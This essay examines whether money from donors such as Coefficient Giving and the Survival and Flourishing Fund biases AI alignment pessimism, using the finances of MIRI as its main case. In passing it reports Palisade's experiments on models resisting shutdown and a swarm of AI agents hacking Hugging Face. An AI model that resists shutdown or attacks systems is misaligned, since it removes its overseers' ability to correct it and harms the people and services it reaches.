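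### The scientists who understated

Climate scientists have been accused, much as alignment pessimists have, of exaggerating to win attention and research money. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues collected studies that compared past predictions with what happened. Most of the predictions came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

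The IPCC's first report predicted more warming and more sea-level rise than followed, but its later reports were mostly about right or too mild. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but the actual rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimeters a year. Temperatures were in the upper part of the predicted range, and Arctic summer ice shrank faster than in any of the models the IPCC assessed for its 2007 report.

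Brysse and colleagues think scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and punishes dramatic mistakes more than cautious ones. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell." Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that many of the scientists' best guesses about future climate were worse than those the IPCC published.

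Poor data also played a part here. For its 2007 report, the IPCC had no reliable model of how fast ice sheets might slide into the sea, and the report left any future acceleration out of its range for sea-level rise by 2100, which was 0.18 to 0.59 meters. Weak models explain why the IPCC had no good estimate of the acceleration, but caution may explain why it used a figure close to no change instead of a rough guess. Several scientists who wrote the report defended the choice as the best judgment possible at the time. The explanation from professional culture remains a hypothesis based on a small number of comparisons, some of which used the same data. Still, a desire for money and fame is a poor explanation for predictions that were too mild.

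Brysse and colleagues' result gives pessimists about alignment some support, but less than it first appears to. The scientists who write IPCC reports answer to other scientists, who can embarrass them for overstating, whereas campaign groups and YouTube commentators answer mainly to donors or viewers. Brysse and colleagues didn't study environmental charities, which might have exaggerated during the same years. Their result applies more directly to alignment researchers who publish technical papers for skeptical colleagues than to campaigners or commentators.

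### What carries over to alignment?

In the HIV and climate cases, people who suspected a financial motive would have been wrong to dismiss the problem. That should make critics of alignment pessimists cautious, but four cases can't show how often funded advocates' warnings turn out to be right. The cases also aren't a random sample, since a threat that turned out to be imaginary would probably not have a UN agency still tracking it decades later.

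These cases suggest where to look for distortion. Pisani changed the story about who was in danger, the obesity papers misdescribed other people's results, and reports of sponsored trials drew conclusions that were less well supported by their results than those of other trials. For alignment, this is a reason to be more cautious about press releases and summaries than about the experiments behind them.

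An error of the same size could matter more in alignment. HIV was still a catastrophe after the 2006 estimate was cut from 39.5 million infections to 32.7 million, but a claim that alignment will not be solved in time depends on a deadline, so a modest bias could reverse it. Suppose a pessimist says that the research needs twelve more years and that dangerously capable AI is ten years away. If the twelve is too high by the same proportion as the HIV estimate, the research needs just under ten years and would finish in time.

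The biggest difference is that alignment has had no equivalent of the household surveys. Blood tests from a representative sample of homes could show whether Chin's or UNAIDS's estimates were closer, even if the two never agreed about motives. Experiments on today's models can settle narrower questions, such as whether a training method stops a particular kind of deception, but they can't yet settle whether alignment research will succeed with systems that nobody has built. A decisive test will be possible only when those systems exist, which is too late for anyone who has to decide now how much to believe claims about this.

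## Who funds the groups that say alignment is off track, and what do the funders reward?

In late 2025, Nirit Weiss-Blatt put the money behind warnings about AI at more than $1 billion, from a small circle of donors (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, she put it at $2.879 billion, from five sources.

| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion | 70.7% |
| Future of Life Institute and related bodies | $486.2 million | 16.9% |
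| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | 7.5% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4 million | 3.9% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | 1.0% |

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth came from a single 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy.

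The total mixes grants that funders have already made, transfers between organizations, and sums they expected to give in 2026. Transfers can inflate the total, because a dollar that moves to a related body and then goes out as a grant may appear twice, but the projections matter more. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. If Weiss-Blatt included that whole billion, it is about half of her Coefficient figure and a third of her total. Some of the billion will also take years to spend.

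Still, she is right that the field has become rich. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine*. The figure combines $5.9 billion already given and $37.8 billion promised by donors connected to effective altruism or Anthropic, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. It covers every cause they support. The group's main complaint, that 99.8% of these donors' more than $611 million in political donations went to Democrats, has little to do with alignment. Much of Coefficient's own budget also goes to causes that give nobody a reason to be more pessimistic about alignment. Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *AI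 safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

### How much of the money pays for halt advocacy?

The charge that incentives bias claims about alignment is most serious for groups whose strategy requires alignment to fail, or at least to be late. These include MIRI, ControlAI, parts of the Future of Life Institute, and PauseAI, a protest and lobbying movement that wants an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. Grant databases list who received money but don't classify recipients by what they say about alignment, so any figure for these groups' share of funding is an estimate.

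Weiss-Blatt's own numbers imply a rough upper limit of 24% on the share of funding that went to halt advocacy. This assumes that every dollar from the Future of Life Institute network and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for halt advocacy, and that no money from the other three sources did. The second assumption isn't exactly right, since Coefficient funded MIRI in earlier years, but those grants were too small to change the result much, and MIRI was then mainly a research institute.

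The first assumption is far too generous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports technical work. Several funders, including the fund, Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, together promised one research group more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Future of Life Institute pays for research and media projects as well as campaigns, and money it has only moved to a related body hasn't yet paid for any advocacy. The true share is probably below a tenth.

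The gap in yearly funding is even wider. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $29 million to AI work of all kinds, roughly a twelfth of what Coefficient committed. MIRI was spending millions of dollars a year, not tens of millions, and PauseAI's American branch had even less money. In November 2024 the branch told donors that its money would last only until the end of the year because, after getting several smaller early grants, it had received nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round.

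That shortage counts against the idea that donors give more to groups that are more pessimistic. PauseAI asks for what someone convinced that alignment will fail should want, yet it was turning to small donors while technical groups were getting eight-figure grants. But donors might have thought protest ineffective or the group badly run, so PauseAI's trouble raising money doesn't show that they disliked its view of alignment.

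The Future of Life Institute is different because it already has a large endowment. It can campaign for years without winning over a new donor, so the idea that researchers must stay pessimistic to get their next grant doesn't fit it well. Its staff still have salaries and a mission to protect, and an endowment that size may also shield an organization from donors who would otherwise tell it that its strategy no longer made sense.

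### What does Coefficient Giving reward?

Since Coefficient supplies about 70% of the money in Weiss-Blatt's total, its preferences matter most. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that will expand "rigorous alignment research" under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to detect and contain misbehaving models, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

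These grants make sense only to someone who believes that the problem is unsolved and that more research could help. Applicants therefore have a reason to emphasize how much remains to be done. But if they say that alignment research can't succeed in time, they give the funder a reason to spend its money elsewhere. They have the most to gain by saying that alignment is in trouble and that their project would improve its chances, which may encourage researchers to say that progress is too slow.

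Redwood shows how the incentive could work. Much of its research is on AI control, or limiting the damage a model could do even if alignment has failed. This work would be less valuable if alignment turned out to be easy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." Redwood therefore depends on donors who think alignment might fail. Even so, OpenAI trusted the group enough to bring it in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026.

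Berger also said his organization became interested in AI safety about ten years ago because the risk had "a low probability, but a really big outcome." Yarrow Bouchard argues that donations to MIRI would stop if its leaders announced that the danger was extremely low. A funder who reasons as Berger does would keep paying someone who thought the chance of disaster was 5%, though probably not someone who thought it was one in a million. That leaves a researcher a lot of room to become more hopeful without losing the grant.

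The same organization has paid for arguments against pessimism. In 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it held an essay contest on AI risk. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect alignment to break down suddenly as AI becomes more capable. A second prize went to David Wheaton for an essay titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Essay prizes can't support a career, but a funder that wanted only pessimistic arguments would have chosen other winners.

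Epoch is a better test because people can build careers there. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the essay attacking Yudkowsky and Soares, all worked at Epoch before they started Mechanize. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch is more than twice what it gave the group over the previous four years, so employing three of the best-known critics of AI pessimism evidently didn't ruin Epoch's standing with Coefficient. This evidence is limited because the three had already left, and because Epoch's job is to publish data, not to judge whether alignment is on track.

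Other evidence is more favorable to the critics. Coefficient Giving's leaders want people who feel urgency. *Project Tailwind* (2026), its call for people to found new AI safety organizations, opens its home page with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." The director of its AI safety grantmaking writes that people who expected powerful AI soon "are looking increasingly correct." An applicant who thinks powerful AI is decades away could still get a grant, because the director considers most of the work worthwhile even in that case, but may have a harder time making their case. Expecting AI soon is different from expecting alignment to fail, but the two views often go together because a shorter deadline makes any research program less likely to finish.

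Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the Tsimerman grant took 12 days from the first conversation. This makes sense if time is short, but it gives people with a different view of alignment fewer chances to object. The assumptions of individual grantmakers therefore probably matter more than they used to.

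The announcement doesn't mention campaigns for a pause or a ban, and neither do the grants it highlights. Coefficient doesn't seem to have formally blacklisted any strategy for reducing AI risk. In 2024 it recommended a grant to Palisade, whose experiments on models that resist shutdown are some of the most alarming in the field. Coefficient says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones." Those refusals would be the best evidence on whether it selects for pessimists, but nobody has published a comparison of the applicants it refused with those it funded.

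Tallinn's priorities are easier to identify. He has said he wants to fund legal restrictions on AI, including speed limits, veto committees and off-switches, as well as constructive projects such as AI for healthcare. A group that argues for such restrictions has a better chance of getting his money than one that opposes them, and a person who already wanted them would find it easier to get funded than someone neutral. This is the clearest case of a major donor favoring a policy conclusion. But the fund he supports gives far less than Coefficient, and a person can want speed limits on AI without thinking that alignment research is failing.

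### What if the donors own the AI companies?

Many of the people who fund AI safety also have large investments in AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has said his policy is to invest in startups and redistribute the proceeds, and has complained that shares he can't sell limit how much he can give.

On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the *New York Times* published an article about Moskovitz, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (reposted as Jacobine, 2026). He and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing," and that Anthropic and its rivals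 should slow down.

Bass (2026), a critic who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, claims that the stake went to Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's foundation, and grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He also claims that the foundation funds both the groups that warn about AI and the organizations connected to METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In his view, the warnings therefore get louder as Anthropic grows, whether or not the danger has increased, and all of these groups need Anthropic to survive.

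Nobody has confirmed Bass's account of the holdings, but if it is accurate, the first half of his argument is reasonable. If a rising share price doubles the budget for safety groups, people will hear more warnings even if alignment hasn't changed. The number of warnings would then be poor evidence about how alignment is going.

The second half of Bass's accusation implies a bias in Anthropic's favor. Groups that would lose funding if Anthropic failed have a reason to go easy on it, for example by describing a problem with its models as manageable. They also have a reason to oppose a halt, which would destroy much of the value of the shares. Bass accuses the same people of being paid to frighten the public about AI and of being paid to protect an AI company. They could do both by exaggerating distant dangers while playing down the faults of today's models. But a group that says Anthropic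 should stop because alignment is failing isn't serving the interest Bass describes. The donor's investment then makes the claim slightly more credible, because the claim resembles one made against the group's own interest.

This conflict will probably grow. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is nearly 40 times Weiss-Blatt's total, though the promises aren't legally binding and will cover many causes. Many employees couldn't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI is also becoming a major donor and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

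Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that this new wealth could amount to $370 billion. If its owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. Less than 3% of one year's giving would match everything Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

People who work at Anthropic have mostly decided that building advanced AI can be justified. Someone who became convinced that alignment couldn't succeed would be more likely to leave, and might give up unvested shares. The new donors are therefore likely to favor technical research and moderate regulation over campaigns to shut their company down, even if none of them sets out to protect it. Some may fund PauseAI anyway. But safety groups can see where the next donations are likely to come from, which gives them a reason to be polite to AI companies before any money arrives. No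 documented case shows a group softening a finding for this reason, so this is still a prediction about incentives, like the charge against MIRI.

Coefficient denies that it is already on Anthropic's side. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. But it does have AI investments. It has promised future equity from these and its biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

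If AI companies lost most of their value, much of the money for examining them would disappear too. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' share prices and would shrink just when it was most needed. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Such a fall in value would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen, who runs a funding platform for charitable projects, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed. A commenter on his questions suggested that safety funding might matter much less after such a crash. This seems right if AI progress had stalled, but not if the companies had crashed because their models did something terrible.

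A safety group's income now often rises with the success of the technology it warns about. Its staff may profit from public fear, but they may also profit from a boom in AI investment, which a successful campaign for a halt would end. These pressures don't cancel out neatly, so it is hard to predict from the funding alone whether a group will be too pessimistic or too complacent.

### Who spends more on politics?

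Political spending has a simpler purpose, since donors openly try to elect people who agree with them. The main industry network, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By mid-October 2026 it had disclosed only $28.4 million in spending and no new donations for the latest quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

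The largest network on the other side is Public First, which Anthropic backs. It had just given $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long worked on AI safety laws. A newer group, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went to one New York race, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at $8.2 million. If the two counts cover the same spending, Public First spent about $13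 million supporting Bores, who lost.

The AI industry's total spending is uncertain. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million for the whole election, but that figure includes the cryptocurrency industry's much older political operation. White found that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates. After the election, Public First celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First has its own reasons to describe the result that way, and it too depends on money from an AI company.

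Supporters of AI safety had enough money to compete with the industry in 2026, and probably spent more in the Bores race, so it is hard to describe them as outsiders facing an industry with all the money. But most of their money supported candidates who wanted regulation, a position that Anthropic and many of its employees share, and a candidate can support regulation while believing that alignment is going fairly well. A policy expert looking for work could have found well-funded employers on either side of the regulation debate, but far fewer hiring people to say that AI development must stop.

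## Did MIRI gain financially from turning pessimistic?

Critics who say that pessimism pays often cite MIRI, which is also the easiest group to check. Its leaders publicly announced each step of their loss of hope. As a US nonprofit, MIRI files a Form 990, a public annual tax return that shows its income, spending and highest salaries. If its leaders became pessimistic for money, the returns should show a financial gain, or there should at least be signs that they expected one.

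### How the pessimism developed

According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the organization in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the group had turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a research program, part of which looked for ways to build AI that people could align, without using the machine-learning methods behind today's models. In December 2019, it was asking donors for $1 million to recruit "as many brilliant minds as possible" for alignment research (MIRI, 2019).

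A year later, MIRI's leaders gave up on the program. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed," because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI's leaders also remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals from other alignment researchers.

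Yudkowsky's public statements then became much more pessimistic. In late 2021 he wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone." On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity." The title was a joke, but he meant most of the rest. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, summarized his view: humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plausible strategy. In June he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons why advanced AI would kill everyone.

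MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change the following January. Its leaders now thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent human extinction, so they made policy and public communication the priority and began working toward an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, they had already lost hope in a technical solution when the public received their warnings better than they expected, and that response also influenced the strategy. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week.

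One employee, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning. MIRI paid her about $220,000 that year, so she evidently didn't lose her job immediately for disagreeing publicly with the strategy. But she disagreed about what MIRI should do, which is safer than telling colleagues that alignment is going well.

### What happened to the donations?

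ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the figures from the tax returns.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end | What MIRI's leaders were telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | $8.6M | Alignment research needs more staff |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M | The main research has "largely failed" (December) |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M | The situation is "incredibly grim" (late in the year) |
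| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M | Humanity is very likely doomed (April and June) |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M | Governments should halt the most advanced AI |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M | Policy and communication now come first (January) |

At face value, these figures are evidence against the critics' view. Contributions fell by 94% in the year of Yudkowsky's bleakest posts. In 2024, the first full year after MIRI announced its new strategy, they were lower than in any other year since at least 2010. Net assets shrank by about $14 million in three years, and MIRI didn't soften its message.

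But MIRI did little to ask for money. It ran no fundraiser between December 2019 and December 2025. When its leaders announced in 2020 that their research had failed, they told supporters that they had received plenty of money that year and would make their case to donors once their plans were "more solid." MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed with *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*. Later in 2024 it planned a fundraiser but dropped it because, as MIRI (2024) explained, low spending and a good year on the stock market had left it with just over two years of reserves. MIRI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists fundraising expenses of $22,430, about a third of 1% of its spending.

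A charity that stops asking for donations will usually receive less, whatever it believes, so MIRI's low income isn't good evidence that donors disliked its pessimism. It also isn't good evidence that the leaders showed courage by keeping their message while income fell, because they had enough in the bank not to need the money.

The 2021 peak is also misleading. About $20 million of that year's $25.8 million came from two cryptocurrency donors, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Buterin gave $4.4 million, and gave much more to the Future of Life Institute that year. MIRI's return counts all of the investor's gift in 2021, but the investor let MIRI spend only $2.5 million of it in each year through 2024 and the rest from 2025. If we spread the gift over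 those years, contributions fall from $12.7 million in 2021 to $4.1 million in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2024. This drop is still steep, but much smaller than the one in the table.

The price of cryptocurrency seems to explain these two gifts better than MIRI's pessimism does. They arrived about five months after MIRI admitted that its research had failed, so a critic could argue that bad news about alignment brought in the largest donation in MIRI's history. But cryptocurrency prices were very high in the spring of 2021, and both donors had supported MIRI years earlier, when it was still hopeful about its research. Contributions had also jumped from $2.3 million to $5.8 million in 2017, another boom year for cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten donors who have given at least $500,000, and four of them made their money in cryptocurrency or built it. Prices can't explain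 everything, though, since they had recovered by 2024 and MIRI's contributions had not.

The clearest sign that turning pessimistic may have cost MIRI money is an apparent drop in grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, including $4.38 million in 2020. All of MIRI's donors gave only $3.4 million in total from 2022 to 2024, so Open Philanthropy can't have kept giving at close to its old rate. A funder of alignment research has an obvious reason to stop funding a group that has lost faith in its own research. But Open Philanthropy might also have stopped because MIRI had no new research plan to fund, or because MIRI had more than $20 million in the bank and didn't need another grant.

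### The money that came back

MIRI finally held a fundraiser in December 2025, a few months after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) said it expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and was seeking $6 million more to reach $16 million, enough for two years.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million, more than two-thirds of it in the last week of the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The $3.4 million total was 57% of the target, but it was still MIRI's largest fundraiser. In January an anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million to complete the goal, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

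So the organization, at least, did eventually gain financially from pessimism. MIRI asked for money to warn people that superintelligence would kill everyone, and within a few months it had raised $16.3 million. Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 89% of that. The book may well have helped bring in new donors, who made up 195 of the 350, since many of them could have heard of MIRI through it or the interviews that followed. These new donors gave only about $700,000, or 4% of the total.

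Because MIRI depends on so few donors, its leaders have a stronger reason to care what those donors think. A leader who changed his mind would also have fewer people to persuade. Moskovitz, at least, has supported MIRI under both strategies, at first through Open Philanthropy. The Open Philanthropy funding, which began when MIRI was still trying to solve alignment, exceeds what he has given so far since MIRI turned to public warnings.

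The recovery came five years after the 2020 admission. MIRI's leaders could have turned pessimistic for this money only if they had foreseen that ChatGPT would make the public care about AI, that they would write a bestseller, and that a billionaire would then give them $10 million. A reward can motivate only people who expect it, so what the leaders expected matters more than what they received.

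MIRI's leaders don't seem to have expected a windfall. In December 2024, MIRI told supporters that its new strategy might be easier to fund than research had been, because extinction from AI was getting more attention and the argument had become simpler. It also said that people who had paid for alignment research might not want to pay for policy work, in which case MIRI would have to scale back drastically. A year later, MIRI still didn't know how many of its old funders would support the new work. These statements were partly appeals for donations, and donors may give more when they think their money is badly needed. But MIRI didn't hold a fundraiser in 2023, when *TIME*'s readers were paying attention, and its leaders probably would have if they had expected pessimism to attract donations.

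It isn't clear that MIRI raised more as a pessimistic group than it would have as a hopeful one. It received $23.5 million from 2017 to 2020, when it was mainly doing research, and about $19.7 million from 2022 to early 2026, not counting gifts from the first eleven months of 2025. Meanwhile, the field had become much richer, and Coefficient Giving's largest grants were going to research groups such as Redwood. If MIRI's leaders had wanted to maximize income, alignment research looks like the better choice.

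MIRI might not have won such grants, which limits this comparison. Its main project had just failed, and its leaders said their next research directions probably wouldn't resemble those popular elsewhere. MIRI's tax returns can't show how much it would have raised if it had carried on.

The failure also suggests a motive unrelated to donations, since people whose own approach to a problem has failed may find it comforting to believe that nobody's approach can work. But Soares openly listed his team's own mistakes as a possible cause of the failure, and MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about other people's proposals before they lost hope in their own. Still, wounded pride would be a more plausible motive than greed for MIRI's pessimism in 2020.

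### Does the book make money?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but MIRI says the book won't bring it any net income, because producing and promoting it cost far more than it has earned. Before it came out, the authors wrote that they would never "see a dime" unless it dramatically exceeded their expectations.

This is MIRI's own account, but it is believable, since few books earn enough to pay for a large publicity campaign. If the book helped MIRI financially, it more likely did so by attracting donors, and MIRI's appeal that December described the book's success at length. But even if the book brought in every dollar that new donors gave in the fundraiser, that would cover about a month of MIRI's planned spending for 2026.

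### Did Yudkowsky's pay give him a motive?

Donations to a nonprofit don't belong to its leaders, who benefit financially mainly through their pay. The pay figures help the critics more than the donations do. ProPublica lists these amounts, which leave out benefits:

| Year | Yudkowsky | Soares | Highest-paid other employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $599,902 |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $277,830 |
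| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $239,954 |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $296,735 |

Between 2022 and 2024, contributions to MIRI fell by 63% while Yudkowsky's pay more than tripled. In 2024 he earned slightly more than the $595,907 MIRI received in contributions. MIRI was paying its staff mostly from savings.

The big raise came in 2023, after he had publicly despaired, so it is a poor explanation of why he became a pessimist. It could still make the view harder to give up. Bouchard made this kind of argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about what the two men would lose if they changed their minds now.

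The returns don't explain why Yudkowsky's pay tripled. According to MIRI's return, the board compared salaries across the industry before setting officers' pay in 2024, and members with a conflict of interest stayed out of the discussion and the vote. This matters because Yudkowsky chairs the board.

MIRI had also paid this much before. In 2021, when Yudkowsky earned $166,490, it paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902, which is within $70 of what Yudkowsky received three years later. The match suggests that MIRI may treat $600,000 as its top salary. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher known for mathematical work on agency, received nearly $520,000 in 2024, including benefits and other compensation. MIRI evidently pays people it considers exceptional very well, and it did so before it made public warnings its priority, so Yudkowsky's salary looks less like a reward for pessimism.

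### What would he lose by changing his mind?

The size of a salary matters less than the difference between that salary and what the person would earn after recanting. Much of the forum argument was really about those potential earnings, which nobody knows.

Kwa, the former MIRI intern, compared the salaries with those at similar employers. Kwa wrote that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000 and probably gets another $500,000 in shares, and that METR pays a senior researcher up to $450,000. Kwa had earned close to Soares's salary as "basically an unproductive intern." Barnett guessed that Yudkowsky could find a job unrelated to AI risk that paid $600,000 if he searched "even moderately hard." Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had the technical skills for even an entry-level job at a company that builds modern AI.

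One participant claimed that an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to a company racing to build advanced AI. A skeptic was willing to bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for one, but estimated that an endorsement could be worth $440 million to Meta if it made a tenth of the company's top AI staff 10% more effective for ten years. These assumptions are guesses, but a famous pessimist who announced that one company had solved alignment would be useful to that company and might be able to charge for it.

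Soares worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI, and could probably return to the industry for at least $236,614 a year. His MIRI salary therefore gives him little or no reason to remain a pessimist.

Yudkowsky's financial incentive to stay pessimistic depends on how likely he would be to lose pay by recanting. Suppose he had an 80% chance of keeping or matching his present pay and a 20% chance of dropping to $150,000. His expected loss would be $90,000 a year, which is a real but modest incentive for someone earning $600,000. With the odds reversed, it would be $360,000. Bouchard's argument requires odds close to the second case, while Kwa's and Barnett's requires odds close to the first. Yudkowsky's outside options are hard to judge because he has spent his whole career in the field at MIRI, and his reputation rests more on his writing than on skills an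 employer could test.

The salary also hurts his cause. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky was unwise to accept it because, whatever AI companies pay, it was enough to damage his credibility with people who might otherwise support AI safety. Laing, whose complaint about the Mechanize founders had started the argument, was amazed that Yudkowsky would leave himself open to such criticism. Another participant said that anyone as worried as Yudkowsky ought to give most of the extra money to reducing the risk. This is a fair challenge to anyone who presents him as a martyr, but it is weaker evidence about whether he believes his own warnings, since many people who believe in a charity's work still keep the salary it pays them.

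### The gift that was meant to free him

During the argument, a commenter suggested that a donor had asked MIRI to pay Yudkowsky this much so that he could afford to announce that AI risk was no big deal and shut MIRI down. Yudkowsky corrected this, writing that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had risen in value, but that it was separate from his salary and didn't come through MIRI. As he understood it, part of the purpose was to give him savings after years of low pay, so that he would feel freer "to speak my mind or change my mind."

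Such a gift is a sensible answer to the charge of financial incentive, because a donor can't take it back if the recipient becomes more hopeful, whereas a salary ends with the job. How much it helps depends on its size, which Yudkowsky didn't state and MIRI's tax returns wouldn't show, because the money didn't pass through MIRI. Even someone with comfortable savings may not want to lose $600,000 a year.

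Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main donor, who had been paying for a rapid advance toward smarter-than-human AI, that alignment might be a problem. The second change was the turn to public warnings. He wrote that if he had to change course again, "history suggests that I would not be out of a job." The first change is good evidence that he will risk losing a donor's money over a disagreement. But he made both changes because he had become more worried, and Bouchard was asking what would happen if he became less worried.

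The kind of donor MIRI looks for might make a third change easier. In a forum thread on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that MIRI doesn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget, because it wants the freedom to try strange things that each have a small chance of working. People who give on those terms are relying on the leaders' judgment, and some of them might follow Yudkowsky to a more hopeful view. Others may trust his judgment only because they already agree with him, and he wouldn't find out how many unless he changed his mind.

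## Does campaigning for a halt commit a group to denying alignment progress?

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares were financially secure, they would have a reason to stay pessimistic, because they lead a campaign for a halt, and the case for a halt is stronger if alignment is going badly. If alignment research began to succeed, people who had spent years on the campaign would have to decide whether to admit that part of their case no longer held.

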